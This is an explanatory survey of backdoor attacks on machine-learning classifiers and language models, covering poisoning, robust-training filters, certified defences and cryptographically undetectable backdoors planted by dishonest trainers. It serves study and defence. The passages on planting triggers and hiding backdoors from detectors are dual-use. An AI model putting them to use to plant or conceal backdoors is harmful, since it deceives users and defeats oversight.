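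If each input has d numbers but ordinary data vary in only s independent directions, the memorization capacity is at least d − s. Here it is 2 − 1 = 1. The backdoor depends on the unused direction. If x₂ ranged evenly from −2 to 2 in both classes, a classifier could avoid errors on ordinary inputs only if w₂ were at most half of w₁. With x₁ also spread evenly, the same trigger could then flip only about 3% of the negative inputs.

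An attacker who has never seen the data can often find an unused direction by picking one at random. In his doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, Manoj (2025) explains that a random unit vector in d dimensions has a component of length only about √(s/d) within any fixed set of s dimensions. If the data use 100 of 10,000 dimensions, that length is about a tenth. A random pattern therefore hardly affects the features that determine the true label, and a linear classifier with many unused inputs can learn it as a trigger.

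A more careful owner can detect some of these attacks. Suppose every ordinary input lies at least a distance γ from the boundary, and no permitted trigger moves an input further than γ. The owner keeps the length of the weight vector at or below 1/γ and requires a score of at least +1 for positive examples and at most −1 for negative ones. A trigger then has to raise a negative input's score by at least 2, but with weights and triggers of these sizes it can raise the score by at most 1. No permitted classifier can fit enough poisoned examples together with the clean ones, and the failure to fit them alerts the owner. The owner has to know γ in advance, and the guarantee does not extend to large triggers such as a bright sticker.

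### Filtering data and training robust models

For other classifiers, Manoj and Blum use a stricter measure of error, the robust loss. It is the share of examples that at least one permitted trigger can make the classifier get wrong:

L(h, S) = average over (x, y) in S of max over G of 1[h(G(x)) ≠ y]

The bracket equals 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Leaving the input unchanged also counts as a permitted trigger, so the loss includes ordinary errors. Adversarial training is a practical attempt to make L small.

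Poisoned data make a low robust loss harder to achieve. To have a low robust loss on clean stop signs, a classifier must still recognise them when they carry the trigger, but the poisoned examples label such signs as speed limits. If there are many examples of each kind, no classifier can fit both. The owner can therefore test the dataset by minimising the robust loss. If the loss is low, the classifier resists every permitted trigger, and if it is high, the owner should reject the dataset. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough clean data, this procedure protects the owner with high probability.

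Manoj and Blum also prove that a method for either backdoor filtering or robust generalization yields a method for the other. Backdoor filtering is a data integrity problem in which the owner has to remove enough poisoned examples for robust training on the rest to work. Robust generalization means producing a classifier with a low robust loss on new inputs.

To get a robust classifier, the owner filters the data and then minimises the robust loss on what remains. The proof assumes that at most a third of the training set is poisoned, that the filter keeps nearly all the clean examples, and that some classifier has a low robust loss on the filtered set.

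Robust training can also be used to remove poisoned examples. The data's owner splits the data at random into two halves, trains a robust classifier on each, and runs each classifier on the other half, because it might have memorized the poisoned labels in its own. The owner then deletes every example whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. This removes poisoned examples because they carry the attacker's label, while a robust classifier gives a triggered input its true label.

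To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 6,000 of 60,000 examples are poisoned, with 3,000 in each half. If the classifiers disagree with 95% of the poisoned labels and 2% of the clean ones, the owner deletes 5,700 poisoned and 1,080 clean examples, and the poisoning rate falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The proof covers poisoning rates up to one sixth, and the robust training method has to tolerate twice the actual rate. Manoj and Blum attribute this factor of two to their analysis and do not claim that it is necessary.

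The equivalence rests on strong assumptions:

- The owner knows the full set of permitted triggers, and none of them changes a true label.
- The family of classifiers is simple enough, measured by the VC dimension of its robust loss, for results on a finite training set to carry over to new inputs.
- A perfect classifier exists in H. Real datasets contain honest labelling mistakes and unusual examples, which the procedure above would delete along with the poisoned ones.
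- The owner can minimise the robust loss. Manoj and Blum warn that this may take an impractical amount of computation. Without an efficient method, the two tasks need similar amounts of data but may differ greatly in computing time.

Under these conditions, data integrity and robustness are nearly the same problem. This is the most direct formal link between the two fields, but it applies only when robustness means resistance to every permitted trigger. A defence that stops only the attacker's actual trigger may be unable to identify poisoned examples.

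### The experiment on handwritten digits

Manoj and Blum tested the idea on MNIST, the handwritten digit set that Gu and colleagues had also used. The trigger was an "X" in the top left corner, and the target was the digit 0. Each pixel ranges from 0 to 1, and both the trigger and the adversarial training could change any pixel by up to 0.3. Adversarial training only approximates the minimum that the theorem requires, because it searches for bad alterations step by step and can miss some.

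| Poisoning rate | Ordinary training: training robust loss | Ordinary training: backdoor success | Adversarial training: training robust loss | Adversarial training: backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 15% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoor worked on every triggered image after ordinary training and on practically none after adversarial training. Results for the other nine target digits were similar. At that poisoning rate, adversarial training raised the error rate on ordinary test digits only slightly, from 1% to 3%.

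Small alterations fool an ordinary network on practically every image, so the robust loss after ordinary training is 1.00 even without poisoning and can't be used to detect it. The loss after adversarial training is a useful warning, because it rises from 0.09 to 0.41 as the poisoning rate increases. But an owner would need clean data or earlier experience to know that 0.09 is normal for this task. Manoj and Blum estimated each training figure from 5,000 images, with an error of up to about 0.02, so the increase to 0.13 at 5% poisoning is real but easy to overlook without a baseline.

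The plain training error, measured without adversarial perturbations, follows the poisoning rate even more closely. After adversarial training it was 2%, 7%, 17%, 22% and 33% at the five rates in the table. Apart from the initial 2%, these figures almost exactly match the share of poisoned examples. The network apparently did not learn the attacker's labels. The filtering proof relies on this behaviour, but Manoj and Blum did not then delete the examples the network got wrong.

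The test favoured the defence. The trigger stayed within the limit that adversarial training covered, and Manoj and Blum chose MNIST because networks can become fairly robust on it. They left open how well adversarial training detects backdoors in deep learning generally. Weng and colleagues found that it may increase the backdoor risk, so the MNIST result is not enough to show that the defence works in other settings.

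### Whether a trigger rule can stay secret

Filtering is possible only while the owner has the training data. An owner who has already trained a backdoored model may instead try trigger inversion, which means searching for the input pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor. A fixed trigger, such as a sticker, is a simple target, but an attacker could choose a rule that many different inputs satisfy, such as a certain style of writing. Blocking one trigger then achieves little because the attacker can produce another, so the defender needs to find the rule itself.

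In cryptography, the holder of a secret key can produce valid signatures that nobody else can forge, even after seeing many examples. A backdoor with the same property would defeat trigger inversion in principle. In the October 2026 preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko argues that an attacker cannot create such a backdoor through the labels of poisoned data.

Let V be the attacker's rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The training procedure A receives a sample S of m examples, each labelled according to V, and nothing else about A depends on V. The inputs in S must come from the same mixture of triggers and other inputs on which the attacker later judges the backdoor. Let B(f, x) equal 1 if model f shows the planted behaviour on x. Suppose that the trained model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on a share ε₀ of other inputs. Then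 the function

h(x) = B(A(S), x)

is a learner for V, and its error rate is at most

ε₁ · Pr[V(x) = 1] + ε₀ · Pr[V(x) = 0]

The proof uses the backdoored model as a classifier for the rule, counting x as a trigger if the model misbehaves on it. Training used nothing about V except the labelled examples, so anyone with as many examples of the same kind can run the same training procedure and get an equally good classifier. If half of the inputs are triggers, and the model behaves normally on 5% of them and misbehaves on 1% of the rest, the classifier is wrong on 3% of inputs.

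The defender can therefore reconstruct any learnable rule from no more examples than the attacker used, and poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn. Hiding a secret key does not help the attacker, because a defender with white-box access can see a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

The condition on misfires is necessary because a model that misbehaves on every input has an attack success rate of 100%, but nobody could learn the trigger rule from it.

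According to Kaneko, Manoj and Blum's earlier theorems limit poisoning within the class of learnable rules, and the new lemma proves that poisoning cannot go beyond that class.

### Tests on language models

Kaneko tested the argument by fine-tuning four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. The attacker's version learned to answer triggers with a fixed phrase, and the defender's version learned to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. Both versions started from the same model and trained on the same number of labelled examples.

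In the main test, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and counted the input as a trigger if the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing would score 0.50.

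| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Both rules contained a secret, but only the easy rule produced a working backdoor. The defender recovered that backdoor almost as accurately as the attacker had installed it. With the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, but they had memorized many of these examples without learning a rule that applied to new ones.

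A second test used triggers that required from one to ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko recorded how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reduce their error to 5%. The typical numbers for the two were the same or one step apart on a scale of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. One step is about a factor of three, so the results support only a rough match. The defender never needed fewer examples than the attacker.

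Kaneko also applied the method to three published attacks whose triggers are sentence structure, writing style and word statistics. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

These results agree with the lemma, although the hard rule is a limited test of it. Sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic security, and the rule is hard mainly for training methods that adjust a neural network's weights gradually. The experiment therefore shows only that standard fine-tuning fails for both sides, while the proof covers every efficient training procedure.

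### Where the defender gets examples

The largest practical limit is that the defender must already have representative, correctly labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko suggests that they could come from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or from investigating an incident. A company that has never seen its model misbehave has no examples from either source. Full access to the weights does not supply them, and an attacker can make them harder to find by choosing a rare trigger. The lemma covers only reconstructing the rule, so it does not help the company detect a backdoor.

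One of Kaneko's experiments measured how much extra data a defender needs when it has to find its own examples. Piccolo, an existing trigger inversion program, proposed likely triggers, and the labels came from the backdoored model's behaviour. With triggers of one or two strings, the defender needed no more data than with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, it needed about one step more. With nine, some runs failed to reach 5% error with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. Kaneko also points to a 2025 method by Goldwasser and colleagues that removes backdoors without detecting them, which may suit defenders who cannot get representative triggers.

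The lemma also does not cover training inputs that the attacker has optimised against the secret rule, since these can carry information that the labels do not. It therefore does not apply to clean-label attacks that depend on specially altered images. On a strict reading, it also does not apply to the attack by Chen and colleagues with almost transparent glasses, because the trigger was fainter in training than at test time. Nor does it cover backdoors that enter through the weights or the randomness of training, where cryptographic hiding is possible.

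The proof is simple enough to check by hand, but other researchers have had little time to repeat the experiments.

### Certified guarantees for inputs and for data

Adversarial training and trigger inversion may work well, but they offer no guarantee for any particular prediction. A certified guarantee is a proof that a prediction cannot change under any alteration within a stated limit. Researchers first developed these proofs for altered inputs and later adapted them to altered training data.

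Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019, certifies inputs. The owner makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, and takes the label that the classifier gives most often. A small alteration by an attacker moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and because the old and new clouds largely overlap, the vote can shift only a little. Suppose that the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, that the leading label gets at least a share p_A of the votes, and that every other label gets at most p_B. Then no alteration smaller than

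R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. The owner has to estimate the vote shares from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a stated high probability.

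This guarantee covers the label's stability but not its correctness. If the training data were poisoned, smoothing may certify that the model will classify a stop sign with a trigger as a speed-limit sign under every small change to the input.

Weber and colleagues extended the method to backdoors in *RAB*, first released in 2020. Their idea was to treat the training set as part of the input. The owner makes many noisy versions of the training set, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. The same kind of formula then limits the combined size of all alterations to the training images:

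√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) < R

Here δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the changes to individual images. If R is again 0.64 and the attacker alters 100 images equally, each change has to stay below 0.064 for the guarantee to hold. A trigger that turns nine black pixels white has a size of 3, so even one image containing it would exceed the limit. Such guarantees therefore work much better against faint triggers in a few images than against a visible sticker. Adding noise to the images also gives no guarantee against changed labels, which need separate treatment.

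Levine and Feizi's partition voting, also from 2020, assumes a limit on the number of altered examples rather than on the size of each alteration. The owner divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only the model trained on its part, however extreme the alteration or the false label.

Suppose that 100 models vote on a photograph, with 64 votes for "stop", 20 for "speed limit" and 16 for other labels, so "stop" leads by 44. An attacker can do the most damage with one altered example by changing a "stop" vote to "speed limit", which reduces the lead by two. After 21 alterations, "stop" still wins by 43 to 41. A 22nd could produce a tie at 42, and the result would depend on the tie-breaking rule. The owner can therefore certify this prediction against any 21 alterations without knowing which examples the attacker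 might have changed.

The calculation assumes that an altered example stays in its original part. If the owner assigns examples to parts by a fingerprint of their contents, as Levine and Feizi do, altering an example can move it to another part and affect two models. In that case, only 10 alterations are guaranteed to be harmless.

| Method | What the guarantee limits | What the owner has to run | What remains unprotected |
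|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Size of the change to one input | One model on many noisy copies of the input | Poisoned training data |
| RAB | Combined size of changes to training images | Many models, each trained on a noisy dataset | Large or visible triggers |
| Partition voting | Number of altered training examples | One model for each part of the data | The direct effect of a change to the test input |

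The last entry matters for backdoors because the attacker also alters the test input. If a stop sign has a sticker on it, partition voting can prove that a few poisoned examples did not decide its label, but not that models trained on clean data would classify the sign correctly. Gu and colleagues found that a sticker can mislead even clean models.

Partition voting reduces the data available to each model. With 50,000 images and 100 parts, each model learns from 500. Using more parts further limits the influence of one poisoned example but makes each model less accurate, which tends to shrink the winning label's lead. The 21 alterations in the example above are 0.04% of the dataset. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify.

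*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for calculating whether a given number of false labels can change a prediction. Because the calculation is exact, a failed certificate means that a successful attack exists in the paper's mathematical model of training. The method covers only false labels and relies on an approximation that describes very wide networks.

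RAB and partition voting require the owner to control training. A company that outsources training cannot confirm from the votes alone that the trainer divided the data as instructed or added the right noise.

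## What theory says about a dishonest trainer

A company that outsources training gives up the control that RAB and partition voting require. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied what a dishonest trainer could do with that control. In their example, a bank pays a service provider to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The classifier passes the bank's accuracy test on records it has held back. But the provider knows a secret way to turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, for instance the last digits of the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the bank could detect the backdoor with any test.

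### Defining an undetectable backdoor

The definition compares two trainers. The honest trainer runs the agreed procedure and returns a classifier h. The dishonest trainer returns a classifier h̃ and keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, it can take an input x and quickly compute an altered input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x), with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ

The labels are +1 and −1, and γ limits the size of the change. Unlike the sticker in BadNets, the change can differ between inputs. If h̃ labelled x correctly, x′ is also an adversarial example.

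A test T is a program that examines a classifier and outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr[T(h̃) = 1] − Pr[T(h) = 1]| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. The difference between the rates at which a test flags backdoored and clean classifiers is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of n. A test that flags 30% of backdoored classifiers and 30% of clean ones therefore doesn't distinguish between them. Since a test may also measure accuracy, an undetectable backdoor has to preserve the accuracy that honest training would give.

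Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only query the classifier, while white-box undetectability also covers tests that read its full description, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved three main results, each depending on an unproven cryptographic assumption that most experts believe.

| Models covered | What the tests can see | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers from any efficient training procedure | Answers to queries | One-way functions exist |
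| Networks with one hidden layer of random Fourier features | All weights and the training data | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | All weights and the training data | The planted clique problem is hard on average |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on such functions. Lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The planted clique problem is to detect a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random network.

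### A digital signature as the trigger

The first result relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. Suppose the bank's classifier behaves normally unless certain digits in an application form a valid signature on the rest. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but it has practically no chance of submitting one with a valid signature, so it gets the same answers a clean classifier would give.

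The theorem based on this idea covers every efficient training procedure. Its main condition is that the input has room for the signature. If a signature has n bits, the attacker alters at most n + 1 of the input's values. A 2,048-bit signature therefore changes at most 1.4% of the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 pixel colour image. A short loan application might not have enough room.

The bank could not find a single input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ, even with all the weights. It might still notice that part of the network checks signatures, so the theorem does not guarantee white-box undetectability.

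The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means seeing many triggered inputs does not help anyone produce another. Kaneko's lemma rules out such a backdoor if the attacker can only label poisoned examples, but a trainer can write the weights directly, so the lemma does not apply.

### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

In a network with random Fourier features, the first layer computes waves whose directions the trainer draws at random and then leaves fixed. Only the final layer learns from data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and still plant a white-box undetectable backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. An efficient test that could detect the altered numbers could also be used to solve lattice problems that underlie modern cryptography.

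The theorem requires the final layer to classify every valid input with at least a small margin. If the margin condition holds only for some inputs, the backdoor is guaranteed to work only on those.

In theory, the attacker can make very small changes to an input. For any fixed whole number c, the attacker needs to alter at most about d^(1/c) of the input's d values. With d = 10,000 and c = 4, that is ten values. However, the proof then depends on a lattice problem in about ten dimensions, which a computer can easily solve. Practical lattice cryptography uses hundreds of dimensions. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so it does not establish that a ten-value trigger would be secure in a network of this size.

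Anyone who sees one input both with and without this backdoor's trigger can copy the trigger and activate the backdoor on any other input.

### What this means for certifying robustness

Suppose a training procedure always produces robust classifiers, meaning that no change to an input of size γ or less alters its label. This is an idealisation, because any classifier that uses both labels has some inputs near its boundary. Suppose also that a certifier, a program that examines only the finished classifier, approves 95% of these classifiers.

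If the procedure has an undetectable backdoor, the certifier must also approve about 95% of the backdoored classifiers, because otherwise it would detect the backdoor. All of those approvals are wrong, since every input to a backdoored classifier has an adversarial example. The certifier could avoid these errors only by rejecting nearly all the honest classifiers as well.

This means that no efficient program can, by inspection alone, approve robust classifiers and reliably reject the others. If the program can only query the classifier, the conclusion applies to every training procedure, because the signature theorem covers them all. It applies to a program that can read the weights only when the training procedure has a white-box undetectable backdoor.

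Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the white-box random Fourier construction, an outsider without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples even stronger than the trainer's. Because backdoored classifiers in this construction are indistinguishable from honest ones, the same search must succeed about equally often on both. Neither kind is robust, so the 2022 proof does not supply a robust classifier and a backdoored counterpart that remain indistinguishable under full inspection.

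The argument also leaves some kinds of certification open. An honest trainer might be able to prove that a particular classifier is robust, which a dishonest trainer could not do for a backdoored one because a false statement has no valid proof. The proof would have to use something the trainer learned during training, since a proof the client could efficiently derive from the weights would again be certification by inspection. Verified training is another option, because it gives the client evidence of how the classifier was produced. An exhaustive search of all small changes could also determine whether the classifier is robust, but it would take an impractical amount of computation.

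Cryptography can also help the defender. Goldwasser and colleagues mention earlier work by Garg and colleagues, who used digital signatures to build classifiers whose adversarial examples no efficient attacker can find. A robust classifier with a non-replicable backdoor looks similar to an outsider. Every input has an adversarial example that only the key holder can find, so tests by outside attackers would give the client false confidence.

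### Backdoors in standard networks

The white-box theorems of 2022 cover only networks with one hidden layer. In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a wider class of networks and to language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of rewriting programs so that any two with the same behaviour become impossible to tell apart. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this method is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the honest models in the proof have to contain obfuscated programs. Finding such a program in an ordinary image classifier would be a good reason to reject the classifier.

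Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, a paper from May, consider image classifiers that somebody else has already trained honestly. Their attacker makes sparse changes to the fully connected layers at the end of the network. A proof of undetectability needs a set of clean models for comparison, but nobody can describe mathematically how the weights of honestly trained networks vary. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored network with the original network plus random noise. Their theorem has several conditions:

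- Sparse PCA is hard. This is the problem of detecting a faint pattern that affects only a few unknown coordinates of noisy data.
- The original network classifies nearly all inputs by a clear margin, and the noise is too small to overcome it.
- The hidden pattern is weak enough compared with the noise, and the number of altered layers stays fixed as they become wider.

Under these conditions, the advantage of any efficient test approaches zero as the layers get wider. It may not become negligible in the cryptographic sense, so this guarantee is weaker than the 2022 guarantee.

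Choudhary and colleagues argue that the comparison with a noisy network is fair because the noise almost never changes a label, so any sound detector must call the noisy network clean. This is convincing if the detector has to judge a network by its behaviour. But the theorem does not cover a platform that refuses any model with unexplained noise in its weights, or a user who has the original network and can see at once that somebody has changed it.

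They tested the attack on photographs (CIFAR-10), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), with a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The last column gives the attack success rate after 20 rounds of further training on a few hundred clean images. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success | Success after further training |
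|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, transformer | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, convolutional | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, transformer | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
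| GTSRB, transformer | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The noisy reference networks stayed within 0.2 points of the original accuracy, while six of the nine backdoored networks lost about 6 to 9 points. A user who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told the two kinds apart with an ordinary test set. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers, but it means the guarantee is of little use for networks of this size. The transformers are a more serious concern because they lost at most 1.4 points. Three existing detectors also did little better than chance.

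Part of the attack's success comes from the trigger itself. When the trigger was added to images of house numbers, the clean convolutional network assigned 28.6% of them to the target class, compared with 75.5% for the backdoored one.

Bogdanov and colleagues mention another 2026 construction, which uses the latent space of modern classifiers (their internal representation of an input). Its developers report that the backdoor survived several defences applied after training. This evidence is experimental and covers only those defences, so other tests might succeed.

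### Backdoors that unlimited computing cannot detect

Cryptographic undetectability normally assumes that the tester has limited computing power. In their July 2026 paper, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a statistical version, which limits every test no matter how much computation it uses. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random numbers from a bell curve and compresses n values into a much smaller number, m.
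- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the pixel values of a digital image.

The dishonest trainer again changes only how it draws the random numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the best possible test has an advantage of about √(m/n). With n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 0.1, so a tester guessing whether a model was honestly trained or backdoored would be right about 55% of the time. The advantage shrinks as the compression increases, but it does not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

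This backdoor has a different effect from those of 2022. Instead of flipping a label with a small change, it lets the trainer find, for any input, a distant second input that gets nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that an attacker could use such pairs to cause false matches or missed detections. They measure the trainer's advantage by the backdoor strength:

strength = (smallest output gap an efficient outsider can find) / (largest output gap between the trainer's pairs)

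A strength above 1 means the trainer can find closer pairs than any efficient outsider. If lattice problems are hard, the strength is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With the same n and m, and β = 1, this bound is about 10²⁷. The random Fourier backdoor has a strength below 1.

The theorem does not resolve the usual robustness question, because its conditions already limit how much a small change to the input can change the output. It does show that a client cannot certify by inspection that clearly different inputs will get clearly different outputs. Even honestly trained networks of this kind have pairs of clearly different inputs with close outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. A trainer who secretly knows such a pair can use it to prove that it trained the model, and anyone can check the claim with two queries.

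### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Further training does this inconsistently, as the table above shows. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. However, a client who noticed that further training had no effect would have reason to be suspicious.

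Goldwasser and colleagues also considered averaging the classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of each input, as in randomized smoothing. For a model h with outputs between −1 and +1 and noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed model h_σ satisfies

|h_σ(x) − h_σ(x′)| ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

If a smoothed model handles an ordinary application correctly and with enough confidence, no sufficiently small trigger can reverse its decision. This holds for every model, including a malicious one.

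Smoothing reduces accuracy. If the true output changes by at most L per unit of distance and inputs are spread evenly over their range, smoothing adds an average error of at most 2Lσ√d. These two bounds guarantee little protection for images. Suppose pixels range from 0 to 255 and the true output is −1 for some image and +1 for another. To keep the bound on the added error below 0.1, σ can be at most about 6.4. An output of +1 is then certain to stay positive only if the trigger's size is below 1.7, which is less than a change of two shades in one pixel. A client can choose a larger σ and measure the actual loss of accuracy on its own data, but an attacker who knows σ can prepare a larger trigger.

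Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead use known structure in the correct answers. In a standard example from computer science, an input x is a string of bits, and its true label is whether the number of ones in a fixed but unknown set of positions is odd or even. The client picks a random string r, flips the bits of x wherever r has a one, and queries the model on the result and on r. If the two answers differ, the label of x is "odd", and if they agree, it is "even".

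Each query on its own is completely random, so the model never receives the attacker's trigger. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, this method is wrong at most 2% of the time, even on a triggered input. A majority vote over three independent attempts reduces the error to about 0.12%.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this kind for true labels that are close to a linear or polynomial function. They also show how to remove all backdoors at once when the labels are close to a function made up of a few strong wave-like components. Both methods need only query access to the model. The conditions apply to the task rather than the model, so a dishonest trainer cannot violate them. However, nobody knows a comparable rule for whether a photograph shows a stop sign.

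### Detecting a trigger when it arrives

In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the defender a different task. The attacker chooses a function and a distribution of inputs. The attacker then receives a trigger drawn at random from that distribution and changes the function's answer on it, while altering at most a share ε of its answers elsewhere. The defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger for an altered function or an ordinary input to the original one.

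A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high probability if ε is much smaller than one divided by the VC dimension of the permitted functions. Otherwise, the attacker can prevent a reliable defence. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and raises an alarm if the two functions disagree on the input in question. The VC dimension matters because it determines how many examples this training needs.

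For example, suppose the defender needs 10,000 examples to train a function that is 99% accurate, and the attacker has altered one answer in 100 million. The examples have at most a 0.01% chance of including an altered answer. The new function almost certainly learns the original behaviour and disagrees with the suspect function on about 99% of triggers. It also disagrees on about 1% of ordinary inputs, which produces false alarms.

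This defence is efficient whenever learning is efficient. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues also prove that efficient defence is sometimes possible where no efficient learning algorithm is known, as with decision trees on uniformly distributed inputs. However, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so an efficient defence for networks would have to use some further property of the networks that training produces.

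Requiring the trigger to be random is a strong restriction on the attacker. The sticker in BadNets violates it, because the attacker chose a pattern that ordinary road signs almost never carry. A dishonest trainer in the bank example can also choose its own triggers, so these positive results do not protect the bank.

### What clean data cannot guarantee

The bank could demand a proof that the provider ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Cryptographic methods can produce such a proof, and a client can check it with little computation, but producing it takes the provider considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also has to cover the random numbers, because the attack on random Fourier features changes only those. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the numbers, require a proof that the provider drew them correctly, or get them from a group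 of servers, at least one of which is honest.

All of this requires a fixed training procedure, so it suits a client that knows exactly what to run and lacks only the computers to run it on. A client that pays for expertise lets the provider choose the procedure, and Goldwasser and colleagues left that harder case open.

Clean training data are weak evidence that an untrusted trainer has been honest. If the bank checks every training record and confirms that the provider used exactly those records, it has ruled out poisoned data, but the provider could still have planted a backdoor through the weights or the random numbers. More or cleaner data would not help. Goldwasser and colleagues expect poisoning to be a poor choice for a trainer who wants to stay hidden, because existing statistical tests can often find its traces.

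## Experiments on adversarial training and backdoors

Developers use adversarial training to protect a model from altered inputs, but an attacker may also have poisoned the training data. Manoj and Blum found that adversarial training almost completely stopped a backdoor in a digit classifier. Other researchers found that it made backdoors much easier to plant. The difference depends largely on how the trigger compares with the alterations that the training covers.

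### The training objective

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that make a model's total loss on the training set small. The loss, ℓ, is a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the label the dataset gives. Adversarial training first replaces each input with the permitted alteration that causes the largest loss. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, write the objective as

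min over θ of Σᵢ max over xᵢ′ in B(xᵢ) of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ′), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its label, and B(xᵢ) is the set of permitted altered versions of xᵢ. For images, B(xᵢ) usually contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most the perturbation budget ε.

Training alternates between the two halves of the formula. A program first holds the weights fixed and shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, pulling back any pixel that has moved too far. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. A common setting for small photographs is five shifts of 2 shades each, within a limit of 8 shades out of 255. Each shift takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with five shifts takes roughly six times as much computation as ordinary training.

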